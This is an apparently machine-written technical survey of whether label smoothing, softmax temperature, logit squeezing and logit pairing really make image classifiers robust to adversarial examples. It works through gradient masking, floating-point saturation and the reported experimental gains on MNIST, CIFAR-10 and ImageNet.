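# Label smoothing, softmax temperature and logit penalties: illusory and real gains in adversarial robustness

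## Adversarial attacks, robust accuracy and the ways of softening a classifier's outputs

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Since about 2013, researchers have known that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make such a network mislabel a picture that looks unchanged to a person. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A network is robust to the extent that it still labels pictures correctly after such changes.

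Adversarial training is the best-tested way to make a network more robust, but it is slow. One family of alternatives adds almost no computation to ordinary training. These methods soften the labels that the network trains on or limit the size of its outputs, and leave the rest of the training unchanged. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) proposed two such methods as a possible replacement for adversarial training. However, the usual tests of robustness measure whether a particular search for adversarial examples succeeded, and softening a network's outputs can disturb the search. A good test score may therefore mean that the adversarial examples are gone, or only that the search failed to find them.

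### Logits, softmax and the margin

The last layer of a classifier gives every class a score, its logit. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

A network that classifies images as cat, dog or truck might produce the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a picture of a cat. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the network predicts "cat".

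Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, nearly always the cross-entropy −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, where q is the label written as a set of probabilities. An ordinary "hard" label puts 1 on the true class and 0 on the others, so the loss is −log of the predicted probability of the true class. For the cat picture, this is 0.17.

What decides the answer is the logit margin, the true class's logit minus a rival's. Here the margin is 2 over dog and 3 over truck. When the smallest margin drops below zero, the network gets the picture wrong. Cross-entropy with hard labels depends on the logits only through these margins. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

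L = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Mᵢ))

where Mᵢ is the margin over rival i. Now suppose someone alters the picture so that the logits become 2.5, 3 and 1. The margin over dog is −0.5, the answer flips to "dog", and the loss climbs from 0.17 to about 1.05. Loss and margin moved together in this case, but they are different quantities, and an attack that pushes up the loss is using it as a stand-in for the margin.

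### What the attacker may do

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Given a natural input x, a measure of distance and a small perturbation budget ε, an input x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within ε of x and the classifier mislabels it. Most work on softened outputs measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm).

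Two budgets are common. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range, or eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is much larger, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used both budgets in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and pointed out that a budget above 0.5 makes the test meaningless, since the attacker can then turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

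Changing each input by at most 8/255 can be enough to fool a classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a linear model to explain why such small changes work. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Moving one input by 8/255 changes the sum by about 0.0003. Moving every input by 8/255 in the direction that raises the sum increases it by about 0.96. For a fixed limit per input, the possible change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs.

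The standard assumption is white-box access, meaning the attacker has the network's architecture and all its parameters and so can compute any gradient. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with a principle from cryptography, that a defence should not rely on keeping its design secret.

### FGSM, PGD and the evaluator's choices

With white-box access the natural attack is to ask which way each pixel should move to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of the full size allowed:

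x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here y is the true class and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that its designers meant it to be fast rather than optimal.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

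xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size is η, and Π pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. (Many papers write the step size as α. That letter stands for the label-smoothing factor here.)

Anyone who runs PGD has to settle several things, and the choices matter a great deal for softened networks:

- **Steps and step size.** Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 steps of 2/255 and tested with up to 20. Fu and colleagues tie the two together: with k steps, each has size 2ε/k, so that the attack can just cross the whole permitted range.
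- **Starting point.** The search can begin at the original picture or at a random point within the budget.
- **Restarts.** The evaluator can repeat the search from several starting points and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds.
- **Loss.** Cross-entropy is the default. The main alternative is the margin loss, the largest rival logit minus the true class's logit, which many papers call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner. For the cat picture it is −2 before the attack and 0.5 after, and the network is wrong exactly when it is positive.

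PGD became the default attack through an experiment on the shape of the loss. Mądry and colleagues picked a few test images, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But they tested only networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and the losses may not cluster this way in a network trained with a different loss. The usual strong test is now AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no hand-tuned settings.

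### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters and δ for any perturbation within the budget. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked pictures. After each update the old adversarial examples are out of date, so the attack has to run again on the next batch. Some versions mix clean pictures back in to protect ordinary accuracy.

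The inner loop makes adversarial training slow, because every attack step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) estimate the total time as the ordinary training time multiplied by the number of attack steps. Their run on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, took about six days on 53 machines with one graphics processor each. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that strong attacks make training 10 to 100 times slower.

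### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly after a stated attack. If a network labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly and PGD finds adversarial examples for 35 of those 95, its robust accuracy under PGD is 60%. If a second attack then breaks 20 of the remaining 60, the figure falls to 40%, though the network hasn't changed. Further attacks cannot raise this figure, so the true robust accuracy, against the best possible attack, is 40% or lower.

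Robust accuracy usually can't be computed exactly, because that would require solving the inner maximisation perfectly for every image. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack refutes a defence, whereas its proponent has to show that no attack works. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy for some networks, mostly ones designed to be provable. For other networks, confidence in the estimate depends on the quality of the attack.

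*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a way to test the quality of an attack. The evaluator modifies the defended network so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, then runs the same attack on the modified network. If the attack fails to find an adversarial example there, its failure on the defended network is poor evidence of robustness.

Robust accuracy depends on a search for adversarial examples, so a network can score highly by making the search fail, which is called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines a defence as masking its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. A saturated softmax is the simplest case. Multiplying the cat picture's logits by 100, to 400, 200 and 100, lowers the probability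 of "dog" to around 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to move in. Yet every picture gets the same label as before, so every adversarial example is still there. Softened outputs do not saturate like this, but they can mislead an attack in other ways.

Masking can be unintentional, and it was common among early defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven depended on it; their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. They also listed symptoms of masking. Something is wrong with an evaluation if one-step attacks beat many-step ones, if attackers who cannot see the network do better than those who can, or if random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed.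 Something is also wrong if a much larger budget barely helps the attacker, or if any attack with an unlimited budget ever fails. These symptoms don't catch every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes several measures of how far a network's gradients mislead.

### Four ways to soften the outputs

**Label smoothing** changes the labels. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced it while improving Google's Inception family of image classifiers, with no thought of attackers. With smoothing factor α and K classes, the training label becomes

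true class: 1 − α + α/K  
every other class: α/K

This is the average label if the true label is replaced, with probability α, by one drawn uniformly at random from all the classes. With ten classes and the common setting α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. (Some papers give the true class 1 − a and split a evenly among the other K − 1 classes. Their a corresponds to α = aK/(K − 1), so with ten classes a = 0.1 is equivalent to α ≈ 0.111.) Work on robustness uses much larger values of α. Fu and colleagues settled on α = 0.9, which gives the true class 0.19 and each of the others 0.09.

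Label smoothing was meant to reduce over-confidence. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training never stops pushing the true logit away from the others. Smoothing gives the margin a finite target. In the cat example with α = 0.3, the label is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the loss is lowest when both margins equal log 8, about 2.08. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is pₖ − qₖ, which for cat is 0.844 − 0.8. Because this is positive, the next training step pushes the cat logit down, even though the network already classifies the image correctly.

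Label smoothing helps a little in ordinary training. Szegedy and colleagues found that α = 0.1 cut ImageNet error by about 0.2 percentage points. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, collected similar small gains in speech recognition and translation. They also found better calibration, meaning that the network's stated confidence comes closer to how often it is right. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, smoothing with α = 0.05 cut one network's calibration error from 0.150 to 0.024. But smoothing also erased much of the information in the logits about which wrong classes a picture resembles, and the smoothed networks were worse teachers for other networks.

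**Softmax temperature** divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T)

| T | Logits after division | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

A higher temperature makes the network less confident. In Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, dividing the logits of an ordinarily trained network by 1.9 reduced the calibration error to 0.021, about as low as label smoothing did. A temperature applied after training cannot change the sign of any margin, so the network has exactly the same adversarial examples at every T, but one applied during training can change them because the parameters adjust to it.

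**Logit squeezing** adds a penalty on the size of the logits. Shafahi and colleagues write the training loss as

L + β · ‖z‖

where ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits over a batch of pictures and β sets the strength. A network can reduce this penalty simply by scaling all its logits down, which leaves its answers as they were.

**Logit pairing** penalises the difference between two pictures' logits. Kannan and colleagues proposed two forms, with f(x) for the logits of picture x, d for a squared-difference measure and λ for the strength:

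clean pairing: L(clean pictures) + λ · average of d( f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ) ) over random pairs of clean pictures  
adversarial pairing: L(adversarial training) + λ · average of d( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) ) over pictures xᵢ and their attacked versions x̃ᵢ

Clean pairing looks strange because the two images usually belong to different classes and should have different logits. Kannan and colleagues included it only as a control, to see how much of the effect came from the penalty itself. It did better than they expected, and they guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small. They tested that guess directly, which led to logit squeezing.

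Two features of these recipes complicate comparison. Adversarial pairing already contains adversarial training, so its fair baseline is adversarial training alone. The methods that need little computation were rarely used alone. Kannan and colleagues got their best clean-pairing results by adding random Gaussian noise to the training images as well, and Shafahi and colleagues combined the same noise with both smoothing and squeezing.

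## What the mathematics says about softened outputs and attack gradients

### The margin that label smoothing aims for

Label smoothing gives the margin a finite target, and the loss function determines its exact value. Fu and colleagues write the smoothed loss in terms of the margin Mᵢ between the true class and each rival i:

L = (α/K) Σᵢ Mᵢ + log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Mᵢ))

The second term is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the margins grow. The first term adds a cost of α/K for every unit of every margin. *MaxSup* (2025) expresses this cost in another way, as α times the gap between the true class's logit and the average logit. The benefit of a larger margin fades as the margin grows while the cost per unit stays the same, so the sum has a lowest point. At that point the derivative with respect to each margin Mᵤ is zero:

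α/K − exp(−Mᵤ) / (1 + Σᵢ exp(−Mᵢ)) = 0

The fraction is the softmax probability of rival u. At the minimum, then, every rival has probability α/K and the true class has the remaining 1 − α + α/K, so the network's output exactly matches the smoothed label. All the margins are equal there, and each is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

M* = log( (1 − α + α/K) / (α/K) ) = log( 1 + K(1 − α)/α )

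The loss is convex in the margins, so it has only one minimum. For ten classes, the margin at that minimum is log 91, or about 4.5, when α = 0.1, and log 2.11, or about 0.75, when α = 0.9. Fu and colleagues measured how widely the logits of their trained networks spread at each α, so these values can be checked against their results.

| α | Predicted margin, K = 10 | Measured logit range | Width of the range |
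|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.19 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

The measured widths exceed the predictions by 4 to 12 per cent. Some excess is expected because the range includes extreme values, while the formula gives one ideal value. The position of the range also fits. If the ten logits sum to zero and α = 0.9, the formula gives 0.67 for the true class and −0.07 for each rival, close to the measured ends of 0.7 and −0.08. Networks trained with label smoothing therefore produce roughly the logits that the loss function implies.

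Logit squeezing also gives the margin a finite target, because its penalty grows in proportion to the logits while the cross-entropy benefit of larger logits shrinks exponentially. For two classes, *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) describes a family of losses that add a convex penalty on the network's single logit z to cross-entropy. The family includes label smoothing, whose penalty is log(2 + 2 cosh z), and a squared penalty z², which is much like squeezing.

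### Shrinking the outputs moves no decision boundary

In the table, the logits of the network with α = 0.9 span a range about 26 times narrower than those of the hard-label network. A reduction of this size could occur without changing any prediction. Dividing all the logits by a positive constant works like a temperature applied after training. It does not change the sign of the margin at any input, clean or perturbed, so the adversarial examples and the true robust accuracy stay the same. Croce and Hein (2020) make the same point about multiplying the logits by a constant in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack.

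What matters is how large a margin is compared with how fast it falls as the pixels change. Shafahi and colleagues turn this into a formula by treating the logits as linear functions of the pixels near a given picture. As in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker does best to move every pixel by the full ε. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient, the ℓ1 norm. It reaches zero when

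ε_L = (z_y − z_r) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_r‖₁

where y is the true class and r the rival. The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is the size of the difference between the two logits' gradients with respect to the pixels.

For an image with 3,072 inputs, a margin of 2, and gradient differences that average 0.01 in absolute value, the denominator is 30.72 and ε_L is 0.065, or about 17/255. Under the linear assumption, a budget of 8/255 is therefore too small to change the label. Dividing all the logits by ten reduces the margin to 0.2 and the denominator to 3.072, so ε_L stays at 0.065. A softened network can gain robustness only if its gradients shrink by a larger factor than its margins, or if the gradients of different logits become more alike, which also reduces their difference.

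Fu and colleagues explain the failure of attacks with a sketch that draws the true and rival logits as two curves along a one-dimensional input. In the sketch, smoothing compresses the curves but leaves their peaks in place, and the crossing point, where the label flips, moves farther from the input image. Compression alone can't move that point, because two curves divided by the same constant still cross at the same place. Smoothing would also have to change the shape of the curves, and nothing in the sketch shows why it would. Fu and colleagues write that they have not found out why label smoothing changes the network as it does.

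Shafahi and colleagues tested the linear estimate by comparing the share of images with ε_L above the budget with the share that survived an actual attack. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was 54.97% and the measured share was 56.22%. But 56.22% is also the figure they report for that network under FGSM, the one-step attack, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 45.84%. The estimate and a one-step attack both assume linearity, so they should agree, and their agreement is little evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, the estimate was 56.73% and the measured accuracy was about 95%. Shafahi and colleagues still call the estimate a good ballpark figure for MNIST, which seems generous. The formula is useful for showing which quantities matter, but it can overestimate or underestimate the robustness of any given network.

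### Saturation: margins too large for the arithmetic

An attack doesn't see the margin directly unless its loss is built on it. With cross-entropy, the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σᵢ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

where the sum runs over the rivals. Very large margins push p_y towards 1 and every pᵢ towards 0. In exact arithmetic this would do no harm to FGSM or PGD, which need only the signs of the gradient entries. The trouble comes from rounding, and it arrives in two stages.

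A 32-bit floating-point number carries 24 significant binary digits. To find p_y, the computer adds the rival classes' terms to the true class's term, which is 1. A single rival at margin M contributes exp(−M), and the sum rounds to 1 once this falls below 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸), which happens when M exceeds 24 log 2, or 16.6. If the computer instead rounds the exact value of p_y, the limit is 25 log 2, or 17.3. Nine tied rivals raise either limit by log 9, about 2.2. Above the limit, the computed value of p_y − 1 is 0, so the true class's logit no longer contributes to the gradient.

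The rival classes' terms stay above zero at much larger margins, because 32-bit numbers close to zero can be far smaller than the gaps between numbers close to 1. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers that read marks on ballots, reviews the limits. The smallest number with full precision is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, which corresponds to a margin of 87.3. Smaller, "subnormal" numbers lose precision as they shrink, down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, a margin of 103.3. Beyond a margin of about 104, the rival classes' terms round to zero as well, and PGD has no gradient to follow.

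When the margin is between 17 and 87, the gradient therefore keeps the rival's term but loses the true class's term. The attack direction raises the rival's logit but does not include the effect on the true class's logit. The attack may still succeed, but it no longer follows the direction that lowers the margin fastest.

The ballot study reports an example from each range. A picture with a margin of 36.6 gave a usable gradient, while one with a margin of 97.8 gave exactly zero. A subnormal number can still represent exp(−97.8), which is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, so the software apparently discarded subnormal numbers. These were ordinary classifiers with no defence. In one of them, a 20-layer network trained on easy marks, the gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero on all 1,000 pictures tested. Gradient masking of this type can be a side effect of an easy task and long training.

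Rescaling the logits is an easy way to fix vanishing gradients. Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in nearly every entry and divided its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before computing the loss. PGD, which had been ineffective, then gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness. Croce and Hein also designed the difference of logits ratio loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it.

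Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, go further and blame rounding for the weakness of cross-entropy attacks in general. They sort the logits and regroup the gradient by the gaps between neighbours:

(1 − p₁) ∇ₓ(z₂ − z₁) + (1 − p₁ − p₂) ∇ₓ(z₃ − z₂) + …

The leading term is the one that changes the decision, and its worst-case relative error depends on the gap Δ between the top two logits. The proposed remedy is to multiply the logits by t/Δ at every step, with t chosen to make the leading term's weight as large as possible. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 63.18% accuracy after 100 attack steps with ordinary cross-entropy and 60.09% with the rescaled loss, almost equal to the 60.04% under AutoAttack.

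Rescaling the logits works, but avoiding rounding errors can hardly be the whole reason. In Yu and colleagues' example of an attack that has not yet succeeded, the top two logits are 3.8 and 3.6, and 1 − p₁ is 0.57, far too large for 32-bit rounding to matter. Rescaling also changes how cross-entropy weights the rival classes. In the same example, rescaling with t = 1 raises the nearest rival's share of the rivals' total probability from 62% to more than 99%, so the attack concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach. For networks with moderate margins, this is the more plausible source of the gain.

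Softening the outputs during training prevents saturation. A network at the optimum for label smoothing with α = 0.1 has p_y = 0.91, and even the hard-label network in Fu and colleagues' table, with logits spread over 20, is only just past the first rounding limit. The exception is a temperature used in training and removed afterwards. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits large enough to be useful after division by 100, so removing the division makes its margins a hundred times larger. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains at a high temperature, saturates the softmax in this way.

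### Flattening: a gradient that exists but misleads

Heavily smoothed networks, by contrast, give low-confidence outputs. At the optimum for α = 0.9, the true-class probability p_y is 0.19, so the attack's gradient contains the term p_y − 1 = −0.81, which is too large to be rounded to zero. If attacks fail on these networks, the gradient must point in an unhelpful direction.

One cause follows from the formula for the gradient. When all nine rivals have probability 0.09, cross-entropy weights them equally. If the logits also sum to zero, the whole gradient reduces to −0.9 ∇ₓz_y, and the attack just lowers the true class's logit without aiming at any particular rival. Dividing the logits by a constant can therefore change the path of a cross-entropy attack, even though the same inputs remain adversarial. This cannot be the main cause, though, because in Fu and colleagues' tests a 20-step attack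 with the margin loss, which includes only the largest rival, did hardly better than one with cross-entropy. Perhaps the difficulty is that when nine rivals are tied, which of them counts as the largest is close to arbitrary and may be a poor guide to the class with the nearest boundary.

A second cause is how training shapes the margin around each picture. In MNIST experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, smoothing alone (α = 0.75) reduced the denominator of their robustness estimate, but it also reduced the margins so much that robustness fell slightly. When they added random Gaussian noise to the training pictures, the denominator fell sharply and the estimated robustness rose a lot. Squeezing with noise gave a similar result, but it also increased the margins.

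A simple argument explains at least some of this. Training on noisy copies with hard labels keeps pushing the margins up, whereas with smoothed labels the loss is lowest when the margin equals M* at the training image and at every noisy copy of it. A function that is constant over a region has zero slope there, so smoothing plus noise should produce a plateau around each training image. The argument does not show how far the plateau extends in the directions an attacker would use.

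On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 20 or 30 on the 0 to 255 scale, but this noise covers only a small part of the path of an attacker with a budget of 8. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8 moves the picture a straight-line distance of 8 × √3072, or about 443. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 typically moves the picture by only 20 along any one such direction, and rarely by more than 60. The noise is longer in total, but nearly all of its length lies in other directions. The training pictures therefore cover roughly the first seventh of the attacker's path at best, and the loss function does not constrain the rest.

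If the plateau ends early, the linear estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a picture has a margin of 0.75, and the margin falls along the attack direction at a rate of 2 per unit of ε. The estimate is ε_L = 0.375, or 96/255, which would be extraordinary robustness. But if the rate rises to 50 beyond 2/255, the margin reaches zero at about 5.7/255, well inside the usual budget. The gradient at the picture is nonzero and not especially noisy, but it is accurate only in a region too small to matter, and its direction on the plateau may not match the steepest direction beyond it.

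Shafahi and colleagues report a pattern that fits this account. Smaller amounts of noise gave larger values of ε_L, a local measure of robustness, and better results against FGSM, while larger amounts gave better results against many-step attacks and against attacks that leave the flattened region with an initial random step.

Label smoothing and logit squeezing should therefore raise the suspicion of flattening near the data, especially when combined with noise. The same goes for clean logit pairing, which pulls the logits of different images towards each other and so discourages the network from changing its output much. Saturation and flattening also need different remedies. Rescaling the logits restores a gradient lost to rounding, but it gives an attack no information about what lies beyond a plateau.

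### Does smoothing weaken the gradients?

In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) make the most explicit attempt to prove that smoothing masks gradients. They argue in Proposition 1 that smoothed labels weaken the gradients that update the network, and that the network therefore learns a loss surface that is smooth close to the training data, which suppresses the gradients that attacks need.

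The first step relies on an inequality about the loss gradient with respect to each logit, which is pᵢ minus the label's value for class i. Naseer and colleagues give the true class the label 1 − δ and every other class δ/(K − 1), so δ = α(K − 1)/K in the notation used here. They claim that, for every class, this gradient is smaller with the smoothed label than with the hard label.

This is correct for the wrong classes, where the hard-label gradient is pᵢ and the smoothed one is pᵢ − δ/(K − 1), which is smaller. For the true class, the smoothed gradient p_y − (1 − δ) is larger than the hard-label gradient p_y − 1 by δ. In the cat picture, whose label at α = 0.3 is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, smoothing lowers each wrong-class gradient by 0.1 and raises the true-class gradient by 0.2.

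| Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Gradient, hard label | Gradient, smoothed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | −0.156, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.044, 0.014, −0.058 |
| 0.980, 0.018, 0.002 | −0.020, 0.018, 0.002 | 0.180, −0.082, −0.098 |

Naseer and colleagues may have meant the size of the gradient, not its signed value, since they write of weaker gradients. On that reading, their claim holds for the true class only while p_y is below 1 − δ/2, which is 0.9 in this example. Above that, smoothing makes the gradient larger. In the table's second row, where the network is more confident, the smoothed gradient for cat is nine times as large as the hard-label one. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025), which is about privacy, not adversarial examples, relies on this effect. As a network grows over-confident, the hard-label gradient vanishes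 but the smoothed one does not, so smoothing maintains the signal late in training.

The second step has no proof. Training uses the gradient of the smoothed-label loss with respect to the network's parameters, while an attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, normally computed with the hard label. At the optimum for α = 0.9, the training gradient at the logits is exactly zero, but the attack's is −0.81 for the true class. A small training gradient therefore does not imply a small attack gradient. The attack's gradient also depends on how the logits respond to the pixels, which the proposition does not cover. Even a proof that the attack's gradients are small would not be enough, because FGSM and PGD discard their size.

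Naseer and colleagues' own experiment suggests that Proposition 1 leaves out a relevant factor. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with one-step adversarial examples that started from a large random perturbation. As they lowered the true class's label from 1 to 0.25 (α of about 0.83), accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from zero to about 75%, but stronger attacks showed that most of this gain was illusory. The gradient masking largely disappeared when they trained on 10-step adversarial examples, whereas Proposition 1 predicts the same masking in both cases because it refers only to the labels.

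The plateau argument is also a conjecture, but it at least distinguishes between the two ways of training. Ten-step examples lie where a real attack goes, so a network trained on them cannot satisfy the loss with a plateau that ends before that point. Such a plateau would not set off most of the warning signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues listed, since the gradients neither vanish nor break up. Naseer and colleagues found that the defences they studied generally passed tests for these signs.

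### What only experiments can settle

A gradient that is small enough relative to the margin guarantees robustness. If the ℓ1 norm of the gradient of the margin over a rival class is at most G at every point within the budget, the attacker can lower that margin by at most εG, so no adversarial example exists for that rival when the margin exceeds εG. With ε = 8/255, a margin of 4.51 (α = 0.1) needs G below about 144, and a margin of 0.75 (α = 0.9) needs G below about 24. The heavier smoothing therefore needs a gradient bound about six times smaller to give the same guarantee.

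The condition covers the whole region the attacker can reach, but label smoothing, squeezing and pairing control the logits only at the training images and, with added noise, slightly around them. Two networks can produce identical outputs on every training image and still have decision boundaries at very different distances from those images, so no formula in α, β or T alone can give a trained network's robust accuracy. The architecture, the data and the path of training determine how steep the margins are away from the data, and no known formula gives their combined effect.

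The theory also cannot predict how often a given attack will miss adversarial examples that exist. A plateau of a certain width might stop an attack that takes 20 small steps but not one that takes a single large step or starts from a different point. Determining whether heavy smoothing has removed a network's adversarial examples requires searching for them beyond the plateau.

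## Experiments that reported large gains under standard gradient attacks

### The argument for a cheap defence

Label smoothing first attracted interest as a defence because it took less training time than defensive distillation, which trains one network and uses its softened outputs as the training labels for a second. David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow proposed label smoothing as a substitute in their book chapter *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). It needs only one network because a fixed formula softens the labels. Kannan and colleagues, including Goodfellow, later described the gain in robustness as small. But the method added almost no computation, and the tutorial for CleverHans, a software library of attacks, included it by default.

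Shafahi and colleagues made a more ambitious case, based on how adversarial training changes a network. They found that it narrowed the gap between the true class's logit and its rivals, which they had expected it to widen. It also shrank the logits, and it shrank the gradients that an attacker follows by much more. Stronger attacks during training reduced the logits further. They reasoned that if small logits and small gradients go together, forcing the logits down directly might shrink the gradients too, without any adversarial examples.

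They also found that, on MNIST, adversarial training left about 400 of the 1,024 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer inactive, and so did smoothing or squeezing combined with random noise. This suggests that these faster methods imitate some of the internal effects of adversarial training. But it is weak evidence of robustness, because a network can share this feature and still have a decision boundary close to its training images.

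### Logit pairing on ImageNet

The largest reported gain came from adversarial logit pairing, which takes a lot of computation because it adds a penalty to full adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues argued that adversarial training leaves out useful information. It labels an attacked picture of a cat "cat", but gives the network no signal that the picture is a version of a particular clean picture. Pairing the logits of the two pictures supplies that signal, and should push the network to rely on features that survive the attack, such as the position of the ears.

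*Adversarial Logit Pairing* reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack, while the best earlier defence in its comparison had 1.5%. Part of that gain came from adversarial training with PGD, which nobody had previously scaled to ImageNet and which reached 3.9% without pairing. Pairing therefore added 24 percentage points. With a different architecture, pairing reached 30.2% and label smoothing alone reached 1.6%.

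The attacks behind these figures were weak in two ways. First, they took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255, with a budget of up to 16/255. A pixel could therefore move at most 20/255 in total, so at the largest budget a search that started at one edge of the permitted range, which is 32/255 wide, could not reach the other. Second, the attacks were targeted, so each aimed at a particular wrong class, either a random one or the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because ImageNet contains many near-identical classes, such as similar dog breeds, and confusing two of them is not a very meaningful error. This is reasonable, but it makes the attacker's task harder, and accuracy could be much lower under an attack free to pick any wrong class.

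They reported no attacks with more than 10 steps on ImageNet and warned that future attacks might defeat their method. A re-evaluation later in 2018 found that the ImageNet network was not robust to attacks with many more steps.

The gains on smaller datasets were modest. On MNIST, under 40 steps of PGD, pairing raised accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 46.9% under 10 steps with a budget of 12/255.

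The methods that use no adversarial examples did worse than adversarial training but far better than ordinary training. Logit squeezing with Gaussian noise reached 86.4% accuracy on MNIST, and clean pairing reached 39.1% on SVHN. Noise alone raised MNIST accuracy from nearly zero to about 25%, which suggested that the noise mattered a great deal.

### Smoothing without noise failed on MNIST

Shafahi and colleagues tested label smoothing and logit squeezing with and without noise, using the same MNIST architecture as Mądry and colleagues. They attacked it with 40 steps of PGD from a random starting point, with a budget of 0.3. Without noise, label smoothing gave 0.00% accuracy at every strength tested, from α = 0.2 to α = 0.95. Squeezing without noise also gave 0.00%, and reduced clean accuracy to 64.14%. Noise alone gave at most 13.68% against the cross-entropy attack. Combining either method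 with noise worked far better than using the method or the noise alone.

| Standard deviation of the noise (α = 0.2) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.36% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 99.39% | 15.59% |
| 0.3 | 99.40% | 70.97% |
| 0.5 | 99.20% | 76.81% |
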